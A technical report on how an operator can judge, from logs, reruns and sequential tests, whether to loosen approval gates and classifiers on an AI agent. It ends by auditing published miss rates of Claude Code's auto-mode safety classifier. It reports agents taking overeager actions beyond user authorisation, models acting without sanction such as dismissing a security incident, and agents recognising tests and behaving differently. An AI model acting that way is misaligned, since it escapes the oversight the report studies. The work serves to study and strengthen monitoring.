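Reruns help only if a restored session continues as the live one would have. Let m be the share of sessions whose outcome is unknown, and let γ be the most that restoration could change their chance of harm. The estimated harm rate can be wrong by up to m × γ. If this is at least as large as the gap between the true rate and the ceiling, no number of reruns can justify approval, because restoration error could account for the whole gap.

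For the low-threshold gate, about 35% of sessions had an open outcome, and the estimate was about 9.2 percentage points below the 25% ceiling. Restoration error could therefore account for the whole gap if it reached about 26 points (9.2/0.35) in those sessions. Zhao and colleagues also derive the smallest average number of reruns that any reliable test would need. The table applies their formula to a test that approves this gate at least 90% of the time and an unsafe gate at most 5% of the time.

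| Possible restoration error in open sessions | Fewest reruns needed on average |
|---|---|
| none | 15 |
| 10 points | 36 |
| 20 points | 208 |
| 26 points or more | no number is enough |

These minimums cover only the harm limit and treat the shares in the log as exact, so a real test would need more reruns. They show that an operator can often rerun a random sample instead of every open session, and that better snapshots may help more than extra reruns. With a ceiling of 17% instead of 25%, a restoration error of just over 3 percentage points would make approval impossible.

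Restoration seems to have worked well, though not perfectly. Live harm was higher than the rerun estimate in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. For both gates in the large test, the 90% interval for the difference was entirely above zero, so the reruns probably understated harm a little. Errors for particular kinds of session could be larger than the average difference, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers checked that the files matched after restoration, but an agent might depend on things those checks don't cover. In an earlier version of the test, all ten attempts to restore a session from a later step failed the check, and the researchers left the outcomes of those sessions as bounds.

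### Reruns for a gate the operator wants to loosen

Every log in these experiments came from a gate that let all calls through, so the researchers could only test adding stricter gates. The same method should also work for loosening a gate, but there is no direct test of this. The tests also cover only one family of models, in a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline, with agents that weren't trying to evade oversight.

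To test a looser gate, the shop would need a snapshot from just before the first refused action that the new gate would release. It would restore that state, run the action in the sandbox, and let the agent continue under the new gate. If the shop is removing the gate, it needs one snapshot per session, taken just before the first refused action, because everything logged after that point may change. If it is raising a score threshold and hasn't chosen the new value, it needs a snapshot before each refused action that scores lower than all earlier refused ones. Suppose a gate with a threshold of 0.7 refused actions scoring 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, in that order. With a new threshold of 0.85, the rerun would start at the second action, and with 0.96 it would start at the first. The third action needs no snapshot, because any threshold that released it would also release the second.

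Suppose the shop has these snapshots for the 439 sessions that removing the gate would leave open, and that 12 of the 61 settled sessions included a failure. Ignoring any failures that came before the first refusal, the log alone puts the session failure rate between 12/500 and 451/500, or 2.4% to 90.2%. The shop reruns a random 100 of the open sessions without the gate, and 25 fail. Scaled up to all 439, that is about 110 failures, so the estimate is

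(12 + 110) / 500 ≈ 24%

The 95% interval for the failure rate without the gate in these 500 sessions is about 18% to 31%, not counting restoration error. If the 99 recorded failures fell in 99 different sessions, the rate with the gate is 19.8%, which is inside that interval. The reruns would have ruled out most of the original range, but the shop still couldn't tell whether removing the gate makes a session more likely to fail.

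## Changes in behaviour once permissions widen

Even if the shop learned the outcome of every refused action and found that 1.4% of its 10,000 past proposals would have failed, next year's rate could be different. Without the gate, users may give the agent different tasks, and the agent may work differently. Any remaining reviewers may also read more or less carefully, since people who approve many requests tend to stop reviewing them closely, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

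### A different mix of actions

The 1.4% assumes that 20% of proposals are consequential. Once users no longer have to wait for approvals, they may hand over more database work. If the consequential share rises to 40% and the failure rates stay at 0.5% and 5%, the total becomes

0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.3%

The shop would then be over its 2% limit, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of action. The shop reaches the limit when a third of proposals are consequential. With a risk multiplier of 2, consequential actions fail 7% of the time instead of 5%, and the shop reaches the limit when 23% of proposals are consequential.

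The general formula is

P_new(Y=1) = Σ P_new(x) · P(Y=1 | x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of action x, and P_new(x) is each kind's share of future proposals. The analyst can get the same result by weighting each past case by P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that a past consequential action counts as two and a routine one as three-quarters. The formula holds if each kind of action fails as often in future as it did before, and if every kind in the future mix also occurs in the past data. These conditions resemble ignorability and overlap, with past and future cases in place of approved and refused ones.

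The old log doesn't contain the new shares, but the operator can measure them quickly because they don't depend on outcomes. In a trial with wider permissions, 500 roughly independent proposals would be enough to estimate a 40% share to within about 4 percentage points. Those proposals would include only about 12 failures, too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

If the recorded kinds of action are broad, a change in the mix within a kind can look like a change in its failure rate. Suppose three-quarters of consequential actions change fewer than 1,000 rows and fail 2% of the time, while the rest change more rows and fail 14% of the time. The overall failure rate for consequential actions is then 5%. If the larger changes grow to half of consequential actions, that rate rises to 8%, even though neither type fails more often than before. With a 40% consequential share, the shop's total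 failure rate would be 3.5%. Of the 2.1-point rise from 1.4%, 0.9 points would come from the larger share of consequential actions and 1.2 from their larger size. An analyst who had recorded the number of rows could have predicted both parts from the new shares.

Wider permissions can also change how much work an agent does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude works for longer stretches in auto mode, which spares users most permission prompts, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This is a company's claim about its own product, and the customers who adopted the mode may have been more productive anyway. But if the shop's agent did 25% more work at an unchanged failure rate of 1.4%, it would cause 175 failures instead of 140. An operator with a limit on failures per quarter therefore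 has to forecast the amount of work as well as the failure rate.

### Different instructions, workspaces and models

Operators who remove a gate may also tell the agent to work more independently, which can change the failure rate within each kind of action. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models in 11 simulated settings and varied 12 features of each setting. They looked for unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or people's intentions, such as by dismissing a security incident. Instructions to act independently or to consult humans had one of the four largest effects, while a hint that people would review the model's actions was not among the four.

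The study measures these effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 5% failure rate (odds of 1 to 19) to about 9.5% (odds of 2 to 19). If a new instruction had this effect on both kinds of action, the shop's failure rate would rise from 1.4% to 2.7% with no change in the mix of actions. The real effect at the shop could be larger or smaller. Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify their settings to produce more unsanctioned behaviour because it was so rare at first. Their absolute rates therefore don't apply elsewhere, and the ratios may not either.

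Telling an agent about a gate can also change its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues ran each of 400 tasks with no gate, with a stopping gate that the prompt didn't mention, and with the same gate announced in the prompt. Replaying logs from unannounced runs predicted about 152 stopped sessions. The unannounced gate stopped 153 and the announced one 181, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 12). Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 sessions in each version, too few to detect a modest change. The experiment can't show whether the agent anticipated the gate or responded only to the different prompt.

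The same problem arises in reverse when an operator removes a gate. If the shop's prompt says a reviewer checks database scripts, and the shop deletes that sentence along with the gate, the old log comes from an agent with different instructions. Any reruns should use the prompt the agent will have after the gate is removed.

With wider permissions, an agent may also more often inherit files that another agent has changed without review. In a second experiment, one agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and another then took over its workspace for up to eight more. The second agent violated the policy in 184 of 1,600 sessions (11.5%). When Zhao and colleagues tested it on the same tasks from a clean start, the rate was 17.8%. When it started from a snapshot of the first agent's finished workspace, the rate was about 11.8%, which shows that the clean start caused the overestimate. In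 other settings, a clean start could underestimate the rate instead.

The two agents' violations also tended to occur in the same sessions. Both agents violated the policy in 8.5% of sessions, more than four times the 1.95% expected if their violations were independent. The share of sessions with at least one violation was therefore 19.9%, rather than the 26.5% expected under independence. An operator who accurately measures each agent's rate in separate tests can still misestimate the rate for the combined system.

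A new model makes the old log much less useful. Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged sessions with the same inputs and random seeds, and the original model reproduced all of them while a new model reproduced none. Even with the original model, only 2 sessions stayed the same after a change to the low-level computing routines, and only 1 after a change in numerical precision. A session can differ in wording and still end the same way, so this doesn't show that the new model is safer or more dangerous, but replay couldn't determine any of its outcomes. If the shop upgrades its model in the same week as it removes the gate, it needs new runs or has to assume that the old failure rates still apply.

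### Agents that recognise a test

Most new runs take place in a sandbox, where an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest within its family, so later models may well score higher.

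An agent that recognises a sandbox may behave better because it thinks it is being tested, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences, so recognition can bias the estimate in either direction. In the session reruns described earlier, 25 of 100 failed, and the estimated session failure rate without the gate was 24%. Suppose the shop's agent recognised the sandbox in 60% of those reruns. If recognition halves the agent's chance of failure, the real rate is about 34%. If recognition doubles it, the real rate is about 16%. The rate with the gate could be 19.8%, which is between those two figures, so the shop couldn't tell whether removing the gate makes failures more or less common, even with more reruns in the same sandbox.

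There is less evidence about how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and behaving differently in it as separate questions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers used internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models they examined, but a model can hold this information without using it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

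*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was a test sharply reduced the bias in almost all models. The researchers took this as evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested was unlikely to have caused the bias, because if it had, the note would have made no difference.

An operator could add a similar note to half of the sandbox runs. If the note changes the failure rate, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is in a test. If the rate stays the same, the agent's behaviour may not depend on that belief, or the agent may have already recognised the sandbox without the note.

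The operator can test whether the agent's model recognises a sandbox by mixing sandbox transcripts with live ones and asking the model to tell them apart. Li and colleagues have released software for this. They argue that a model that can't distinguish the two when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. They also found that the results depend on which model produced the real-use transcripts, so the operator should use its own agent's live sessions. Recognition isn't a problem when the operator runs only the refused command itself.

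### Users who approve less and interrupt more

Users change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

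Anthropic thinks that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, but it also gives other possible reasons for the trends. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, so some users may have been changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may have interrupted more because they attempted harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The data covers one company's product, which people use mostly for software engineering.

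Neither trend measures how often agents fail. The auto-approval figure counts sessions without manual approval, whether or not anything went wrong in them. Users probably choose auto-approval for work they consider safe, so even the failure rate of those sessions wouldn't apply to the rest. Interruptions often have nothing to do with failures. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Users also won't interrupt over failures they don't notice, such as a deleted folder.

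The study is more useful as a warning that the mix of cases and the amount of supervision may change. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. (Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.) If the shop's users start to delegate more complex work, they may supervise a smaller share of it. On the other hand, users may interrupt some bad commands in time, so the shop's failure rate after it removes the approval step could be lower than the rate without any review.

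### Tools with no past proposals

If the shop gives its agent an e-mail tool, reweighting the log can't show how often the agent will fail when using it, because the log contains no e-mails. Rerunning the actions it was refused in the past can't show this either.

The new tool can also make the rest of the log less reliable, because it breaks the overlap condition for whole sessions. An agent usually reads a list of its tools before its first action, and the old list never included e-mail. The shop can assume that the agent will use its database tools as before, but the log contains no evidence for that assumption.

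Only new runs with the tool can provide the missing evidence. Suppose the shop runs a trial of 4,000 actions in which the software saves each e-mail as a draft. The agent writes 400 e-mails, and reviewers find that 12 of them, or 3%, would have given a customer wrong information. If the other 3,600 actions still fail at 1.4%, the total is

0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1.4% = 1.56%

The shop should measure the second rate in the trial too, since the agent may use its old tools differently. It also needs to extend its definition of failure before the trial, because a wrong price in an e-mail is neither data loss nor an unauthorised change. If none of the 400 drafts were wrong, the failure rate for e-mails could still be as high as about 0.75% (the one-sided 95% limit).

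Drafts don't show what the agent would do after a customer replies. A reply might contain a complaint, a request for a refund or an instruction that the agent shouldn't follow, and each could lead to database actions that the trial never included. To estimate how often those actions fail, the shop needs runs in which real customers, or people playing them, answer the e-mails.

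## Deciding how far to extend permissions

In the e-mail trial, the true failure rate could still have been 0.75% even after 400 drafts without a mistake. An operator can run the same calculation in reverse to find how many trials without a mistake to ask for before extending a permission.

### How many clean trials are enough

If each action fails with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − e)^N. The operator can exclude a failure rate of e or more at confidence 1 − d once that chance is no larger than d, which means

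N ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − e)

Taneja and Weber use this formula to criticise the common rule that ten clean approvals are enough. At 95% confidence, ten clean trials can't rule out any failure rate up to 25.9%, so they can't distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. The 25.9% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the chance that the next action fails. Someone who considered all failure rates equally likely before the trials would put that chance at 1 in 12, or about 8%.

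| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 86% |
| 5% | 59 | 74% |
| 2% | 149 | 47% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5% |

The last column shows the drawback of requiring zero failures. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time is well within a 2% limit, but it would fail the 149-trial test more often than not. An operator can instead plan a test of 236 trials that allows one failure. Passing it also rules out a 2% failure rate, and the same agent would pass 67% of the time. The operator has to choose between the two tests before starting, because switching to the longer one after seeing a failure makes an agent that exceeds the limit more likely to pass.

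Even a low rate adds up. At 0.5% per action, there is a 39% chance of at least one failure in 100 actions.

Correlated failures change both calculations. Suppose the 598 clean trials came from 30 sessions of about 20 actions each, and that a bad configuration makes every action in a session fail. The operator then has only 30 independent trials, which cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 9.5% of sessions. After release, if 100 actions are split across five sessions of 20, the chance of any failure drops from 39% to 2.5%, but a failure now means 20 failed actions at once, so the average number of failed actions stays the same. An operator who can recover from one lost folder but not from 20 should therefore count trials by session.

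### Combining limits for approved and refused cases

The trials have to come from the cases that the operator wants to release. As Jarmak points out, hundreds of clean service restarts don't show whether an agent can safely replace passwords and access keys. Even within one kind of action, approved runs don show how refused ones would have gone, since the approved runs may be clean more because of the reviewer's care than the agent's.

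An operator who has a random sample of refused actions can combine two upper limits. Let U_A be the upper limit on the failure rate of approved actions and U_R the limit for refused ones. If a share s of the actions that would run were previously refused, the overall limit is

U = (1 − s) · U_A + s · U_R

The chance that U is too low is at most the sum of the two limits' chances of being too low. For 95% confidence in U, the operator can allow each limit a 2.5% chance of being too low.

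At the shop, 99 of 9,000 approved actions failed, so U_A is 1.34%. In the random sample of 100 refused actions, 12 failed, so U_R is 20%. If the shop removed the gate, s would be 10% and U would be 0.9 × 1.34% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.2%. This is well above the 2% limit, so the shop shouldn't remove the gate. Giving 1% of the error to the approved actions and 4% to the refused ones lowers U only slightly, to 3.17%. (Calculating one limit for the weighted sum would give about 2.8%, but that relies on an approximation that breaks down when a sample contains few failures or none.)

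The formula also shows how many clean runs the shop would have needed for a smaller or larger release.

| Refused actions to release | Share of all actions that would run | Highest acceptable U_R | Clean random runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 edits to test files | 0.7% | any | 0 |
| All 200 routine actions | 2.2% | 31.7% | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 7.9% | 45 |

Ten clean runs, far too few in the previous calculation, are enough for the routine actions. The released actions would be such a small part of the total that the shop would stay under its limit even if 30% of them failed. If the shop still doesn't want to release a group that fails that often, it can set a separate limit for that group.

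Removing the whole gate requires 45 runs without a failure. Even if refused actions were no riskier than approved ones of the same kind, 4.1% of them would fail, and the chance of 45 clean runs would be only 15%. An operator who expects some failures should plan a larger sample.

### Published promotion rules

Several published schemes let an agent earn wider permissions from its record, but they measure different things.

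Taneja and Weber derive the required number of clean approvals from the failure rate the operator tolerates. They suggest 29 for documentation and tests, 59 for ordinary shell commands, and 149 for changes to business logic. Thirteen of their 33 action classes, including destructive commands and access to credentials, never qualify. Their published software still requires ten clean approvals for every class that can qualify.

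Because a rejection only resets the count to zero, the stated confidence doesn't apply to the whole process. An agent with a 2% failure rate, which the 149-run threshold is meant to exclude, still reaches 149 clean runs in a row after 965 approvals on average. Keeping separate counts for multiple classes and resources makes the problem worse. With 100 counts, each tested once at 95% confidence, there would be about five wrong promotions on average in the worst case, where the agent's true failure rate is right at the limit for every count.

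In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) also propose a different rule for an agent that learns from one professional. They divide the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculate the share in each that a human had to correct. To move up a level, the agent needs a correction rate below a set threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. It also has to pass a quality score, if one is available, and a human has to authorise the change. A high correction rate demotes the agent automatically.

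Taken literally, the requirement to improve excludes an agent that never needed correction, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Small windows are also weak evidence, since a window of 20 outputs with no corrections is still consistent with a true correction rate of up to 14%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may come from a reviewer who has stopped checking, and recommend planting known errors to find out. Automatic demotion has a similar weakness at the highest level, where people step in only for exceptions and so may record fewer corrections even if the agent gets worse.

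Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate the agent and its reviewers as one system. They tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and a threshold determined which answers to accept and which to send to a human. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · h

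where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the human gets right. Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to review, and about 83.8% of its accepted answers were right. With h at 90%, R is 0.704 × 83.8% + 0.296 × 90%, or about 85.6%.

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence limit for R reached the target. At a target of 76%, one agent had an estimated reliability of 76.2% but didn't qualify, because its lower limit was 72.5%. Another qualified only by sending every case to a human. The researchers aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing thresholds. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

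The results depend heavily on h, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases sent to review from 53% to 76%. It also capped the reliability target at 0.775 for any system that still accepted some answers without review. The paper therefore reports the lowest h at which each system would still qualify, which was 0.677 for Sonnet 5 at the 76% reliability target. An operator can test its own reviewers against that number.

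| Rule | Rate it measures | How refused or reviewed cases enter |
|---|---|---|
| Taneja and Weber's thresholds | failures under review | a refusal resets the count, but has no outcome |
| *The Digital Apprentice* | corrections by a human | as corrections at most, without outcomes |
| *READY or Not* | success of the agent and reviewers together | at an assumed rate of human success |

Only the last of these has the data to calculate how often the agent would fail without human review. Unlike an operator's log, the benchmark has a reference answer for every case, including those a threshold would send to a human. Sonnet 5 alone was right on 72.5% of the cases used to choose thresholds. The review happens after the agent finishes its report, so it doesn't affect the agent's work. Chatrath and colleagues say that when reviewers step in during a task, each policy has to be run or simulated.

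Other schemes leave the threshold to the operator. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) suggests collecting incident reports and the rates at which people override or reject an agent's work, but doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable. Jarmak discusses a practitioner's proposal to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports this figure. Leaving rejected or timed-out proposals out of the denominator inflates such a rate, as does counting proposals approved after correction. If a reviewer corrects the target database in every query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but an unsupervised agent would keep using the wrong database.

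### Releasing permissions in stages

An operator can start with the actions whose worst case is tolerable. Without assuming anything about the refused actions, the shop could release 82 of them, or 64 after allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence. The 60 edits to test files fit within that lower limit, and version control can undo them. The remaining routine actions could come next, after a random sample, and consequential ones later if the evidence supports it.

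*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes similar stages for changes that an agent makes to itself. A frozen candidate must pass an audit before it runs as a "canary", with limited traffic or permissions. It becomes permanent only if it meets criteria set beforehand. The canary needs an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. Restoring the old configuration doesn't undo an e-mail or a payment, so for agents that can change records, the paper suggests that a trial without live effects, or with human approval, may be better than a live canary.

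The shop should write down its rule before it sees any results, as Zhao and colleagues did for their retry gates. The rule should cover the actions to release, the definition of failure, the sample, the limit, and the reasons for reversing the step, which should include a new model version. *Soei* (2026), which proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, withdraws a level automatically if a model upgrade or new production data pushes a measure past its threshold.

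Each stage is also another chance to make a mistake. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that the error levels of repeated promotion tests add up, so a constant level eventually guarantees nothing. At 5% per test, the total reaches 100% after 20 tests. The shop could instead allow 2.5% for its first test and 1.25% for the next, halving the level each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. Later tests then need more evidence. Excluding a 2% failure rate takes 149 clean trials at an error level of 5%, but 217 at 1.25%.

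Operators also have to worry about kinds of failure they have never seen. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next action fails in a new way is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 12 types of failure had each occurred once in the shop's 9,000 approved actions, the estimate for the next approved action would be about 12/9,000, or 0.13%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often a developer checks it. The developer can therefore keep testing until the limit is low enough. The limit doesn't cover failures already seen, which the developer has to fix or plan for, and it applies to refused actions only if the tests include them.

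### Tests that allow repeated looks

Wald's sequential test, from 1945, lets operators check results as they arrive if they fix the stopping rule in advance. It compares how well two failure rates fit the results so far.

Suppose the shop wants to remove its whole gate, which is acceptable only if refused actions fail less than 7.9% of the time. It hopes the rate is about 2%. The shop starts with a score of 1 and runs randomly chosen refused actions. Each clean run multiplies the score by 0.98/0.921, or about 1.06, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.079, or about 0.25. The shop removes the gate if the score reaches 40 and keeps it if the score falls to 0.2. The upper threshold is 1/0.025, which limits the chance of wrongly removing the gate to 2.5%.

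Reaching 40 would take 60 clean runs in a row, compared with 45 in the fixed plan. In return, a single failure cancels about 22 clean runs instead of ending the test. Two failures in the first 20 runs end it. If 12% of refused actions would fail, there is a 71% chance of stopping that early, which spares the shop much of the damage from a longer test.

Wald's test works best when the operator's guess of 2% is about right. Confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every point in a test, don't need such a guess. A related test that gives equal weight to every rate below 7.9% needs 65 clean runs instead of 60. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that sequential tests of this kind don't require independent trials. They assume only that, if the agent is unsafe, each new action has at least the stated chance of failing given everything that came before. An operator who draws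 all the trials from one easy session would violate this assumption.

An evaluator can use a similar score to decide when to withdraw a permission after release. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the score compares an acceptable failure rate with a range of higher ones, and the evaluator withdraws the system when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false alarm. In a simple version for the shop, the acceptable rate is 2%, the alternative is 6%, and α is 5%, so the threshold is 20. Each failure triples the score and each clean action reduces it by about 4%, so three failures in the first ten actions are enough to reach the threshold and end the release.

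A long good record can delay the alarm. If the agent fails 1.4% of the time for 1,000 actions and then starts failing 6% of the time, the simple score takes about another 1,000 actions to reach 20, because it has to rise from a very low value. The shop can start a new score each month and divide the false-alarm allowance among the scores. It also needs to find failures quickly, since a deleted folder doesn't affect the score until someone notices it's gone.

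### Weighing failures by their cost

Under a limit on the failure rate, a lost draft counts as much as a lost customer database. Suppose the shop is considering two groups of 100 refused actions, and each refusal costs $20 in delayed work.

| | Clean-ups of temporary folders | Scripts for the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 5% | 1% |
| Average loss per failure | $50 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss from 100 actions | $250 | $40,000 |
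| Delay avoided | $2,000 | $2,000 |

With a 2% limit on each group's failure rate, the shop would allow the scripts and keep refusing the clean-ups. Comparing expected losses reverses both decisions. Allowing an action is worthwhile if its failure rate times the loss per failure is less than the loss from refusing it. The break-even failure rate is 40% for the clean-ups and 0.05% for the scripts.

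Showing that the scripts fail less than 0.05% of the time would take 5,990 clean trials. Only 100 of the agent's 10,000 proposed actions were these scripts, so it would have to propose about 600,000 actions to produce enough trials, and one failure during them could cost more than the shop would ever save. Jarmak concludes that some rare, severe failures need more observations than a deployment can provide, and that such actions should always require human approval. The shop could also reduce the loss from a failed script. If a tested backup lowered it to $200, the break-even rate would rise to 10%, and 29 clean trials would be enough.

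*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) combines both sides of this trade-off in one cost formula, which adds the cost of human review to a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. The penalty is the same for every error, so the shop would need a separate one for each kind of action. The framework also scores each step's risk by the money involved, but on a logarithmic scale, so a $1 million order counts only twice as much as a $1,000 order. This may be useful for deciding what to review first, but it would greatly understate the expected loss from large orders.

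Expected loss can also be low even when one possible failure would ruin the business. Chatrath and colleagues suggest an additional limit on the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. They require an upper confidence limit for this average, and treat a sample with too few severe cases as insufficient evidence. The worst 1% of a 375-case test is only about four cases, so an operator would need a much larger sample or a firm cap on the possible loss.

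## Checking published figures on agent failures

An operator that can't collect enough outcomes of its own may turn to developers' published figures. Auto mode in Claude Code is a good test case because Anthropic has reported several kinds of evidence for it, in enough detail to check much of the arithmetic. But Anthropic sells the product, and nearly all of the figures come from the company or from firms it hired.

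In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the prompts that ask users to approve actions. Read-only actions and routine edits to project files run without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons for longer about any action the first stage flags. The agent receives the reason for a block and may try something else, so this is a retry gate. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

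### A miss rate from 52 actions

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, which are dangerous steps that go beyond what the user authorised. Nine misses in 52 is 17.3%, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is 8.2% to 30.3%.

Even that interval assumes that the 52 actions are a random sample of all dangerous ones. Anthropic selected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. A dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later could not be included, which is verification bias again. Suppose the employees' agents had proposed 200 dangerous actions, people had noticed only these 52, and the classifier would miss 40% of the other 148. It would then miss about 68 of the 200, or 34%. The bias could also run the other way, for example if the people who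 chose the cases preferred difficult ones.

Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the first stage and to compare designs. A classifier usually does better on cases used to develop it than on new ones, so the 17% may be too low for this reason as well.

The first stage's published miss rate on the same 52 actions is 6.6%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, which may be an average over repeated runs or have a different denominator (four out of 61 is 6.6%). The discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion about the 17%, but the cause is worth asking about, because 20 runs on the same 52 actions are much weaker evidence than one run on 1,040 different ones.

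A later test avoided the tuning problem. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tried the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic's headline figure, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, combines the two sets. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, their new miss rate would be

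0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%

so combining the sets probably flattered the classifier only a little. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### From a miss rate to a failure rate

In the March test, the classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Even if both published rates were exact, we couldn't tell from them alone how often dangerous actions run or how many of the refused actions were dangerous. Those answers also depend on how often the agent proposes something dangerous, as these made-up frequencies show.

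| Dangerous calls per 10,000 | Dangerous calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that are dangerous | Dangerous calls that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% | 17 |

If every dangerous call would do damage, the fourth column is the failure rate of refused cases, which is missing from the shop's log. That rate ranges from 2% to 68% for the same classifier.

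Since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, have included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at the false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. We therefore can't tell from the block rate alone whether the blocks at Gusto stopped serious damage or were nearly all mistakes.

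### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

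| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The announcement gives the totals for each gate and the two counts on which the gates disagreed, and the other counts can be calculated by subtraction. The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%.

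Planting the commands solves the missing-outcome problem for miss rates. The researchers knew which prompts were dangerous before anyone made a decision, so they could count each case whether or not anyone noticed it. Both gates also judged every case.

The table gives a rough idea of how much the selection in the March test could matter. The classifier missed 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused (4.2%) and 110 of the 910 they approved (12.1%). Researchers who had collected only refused commands would have reported a miss rate of 4.2% instead of 11.0%. The March figure isn't necessarily wrong by the same factor, since some of its cases came from later flags and the people refusing were Anthropic's own employees. But the lower miss rate on refused commands fits the suspicion that dangerous actions that people notice are also easier for a classifier to catch.

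For a similar reason, these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16.

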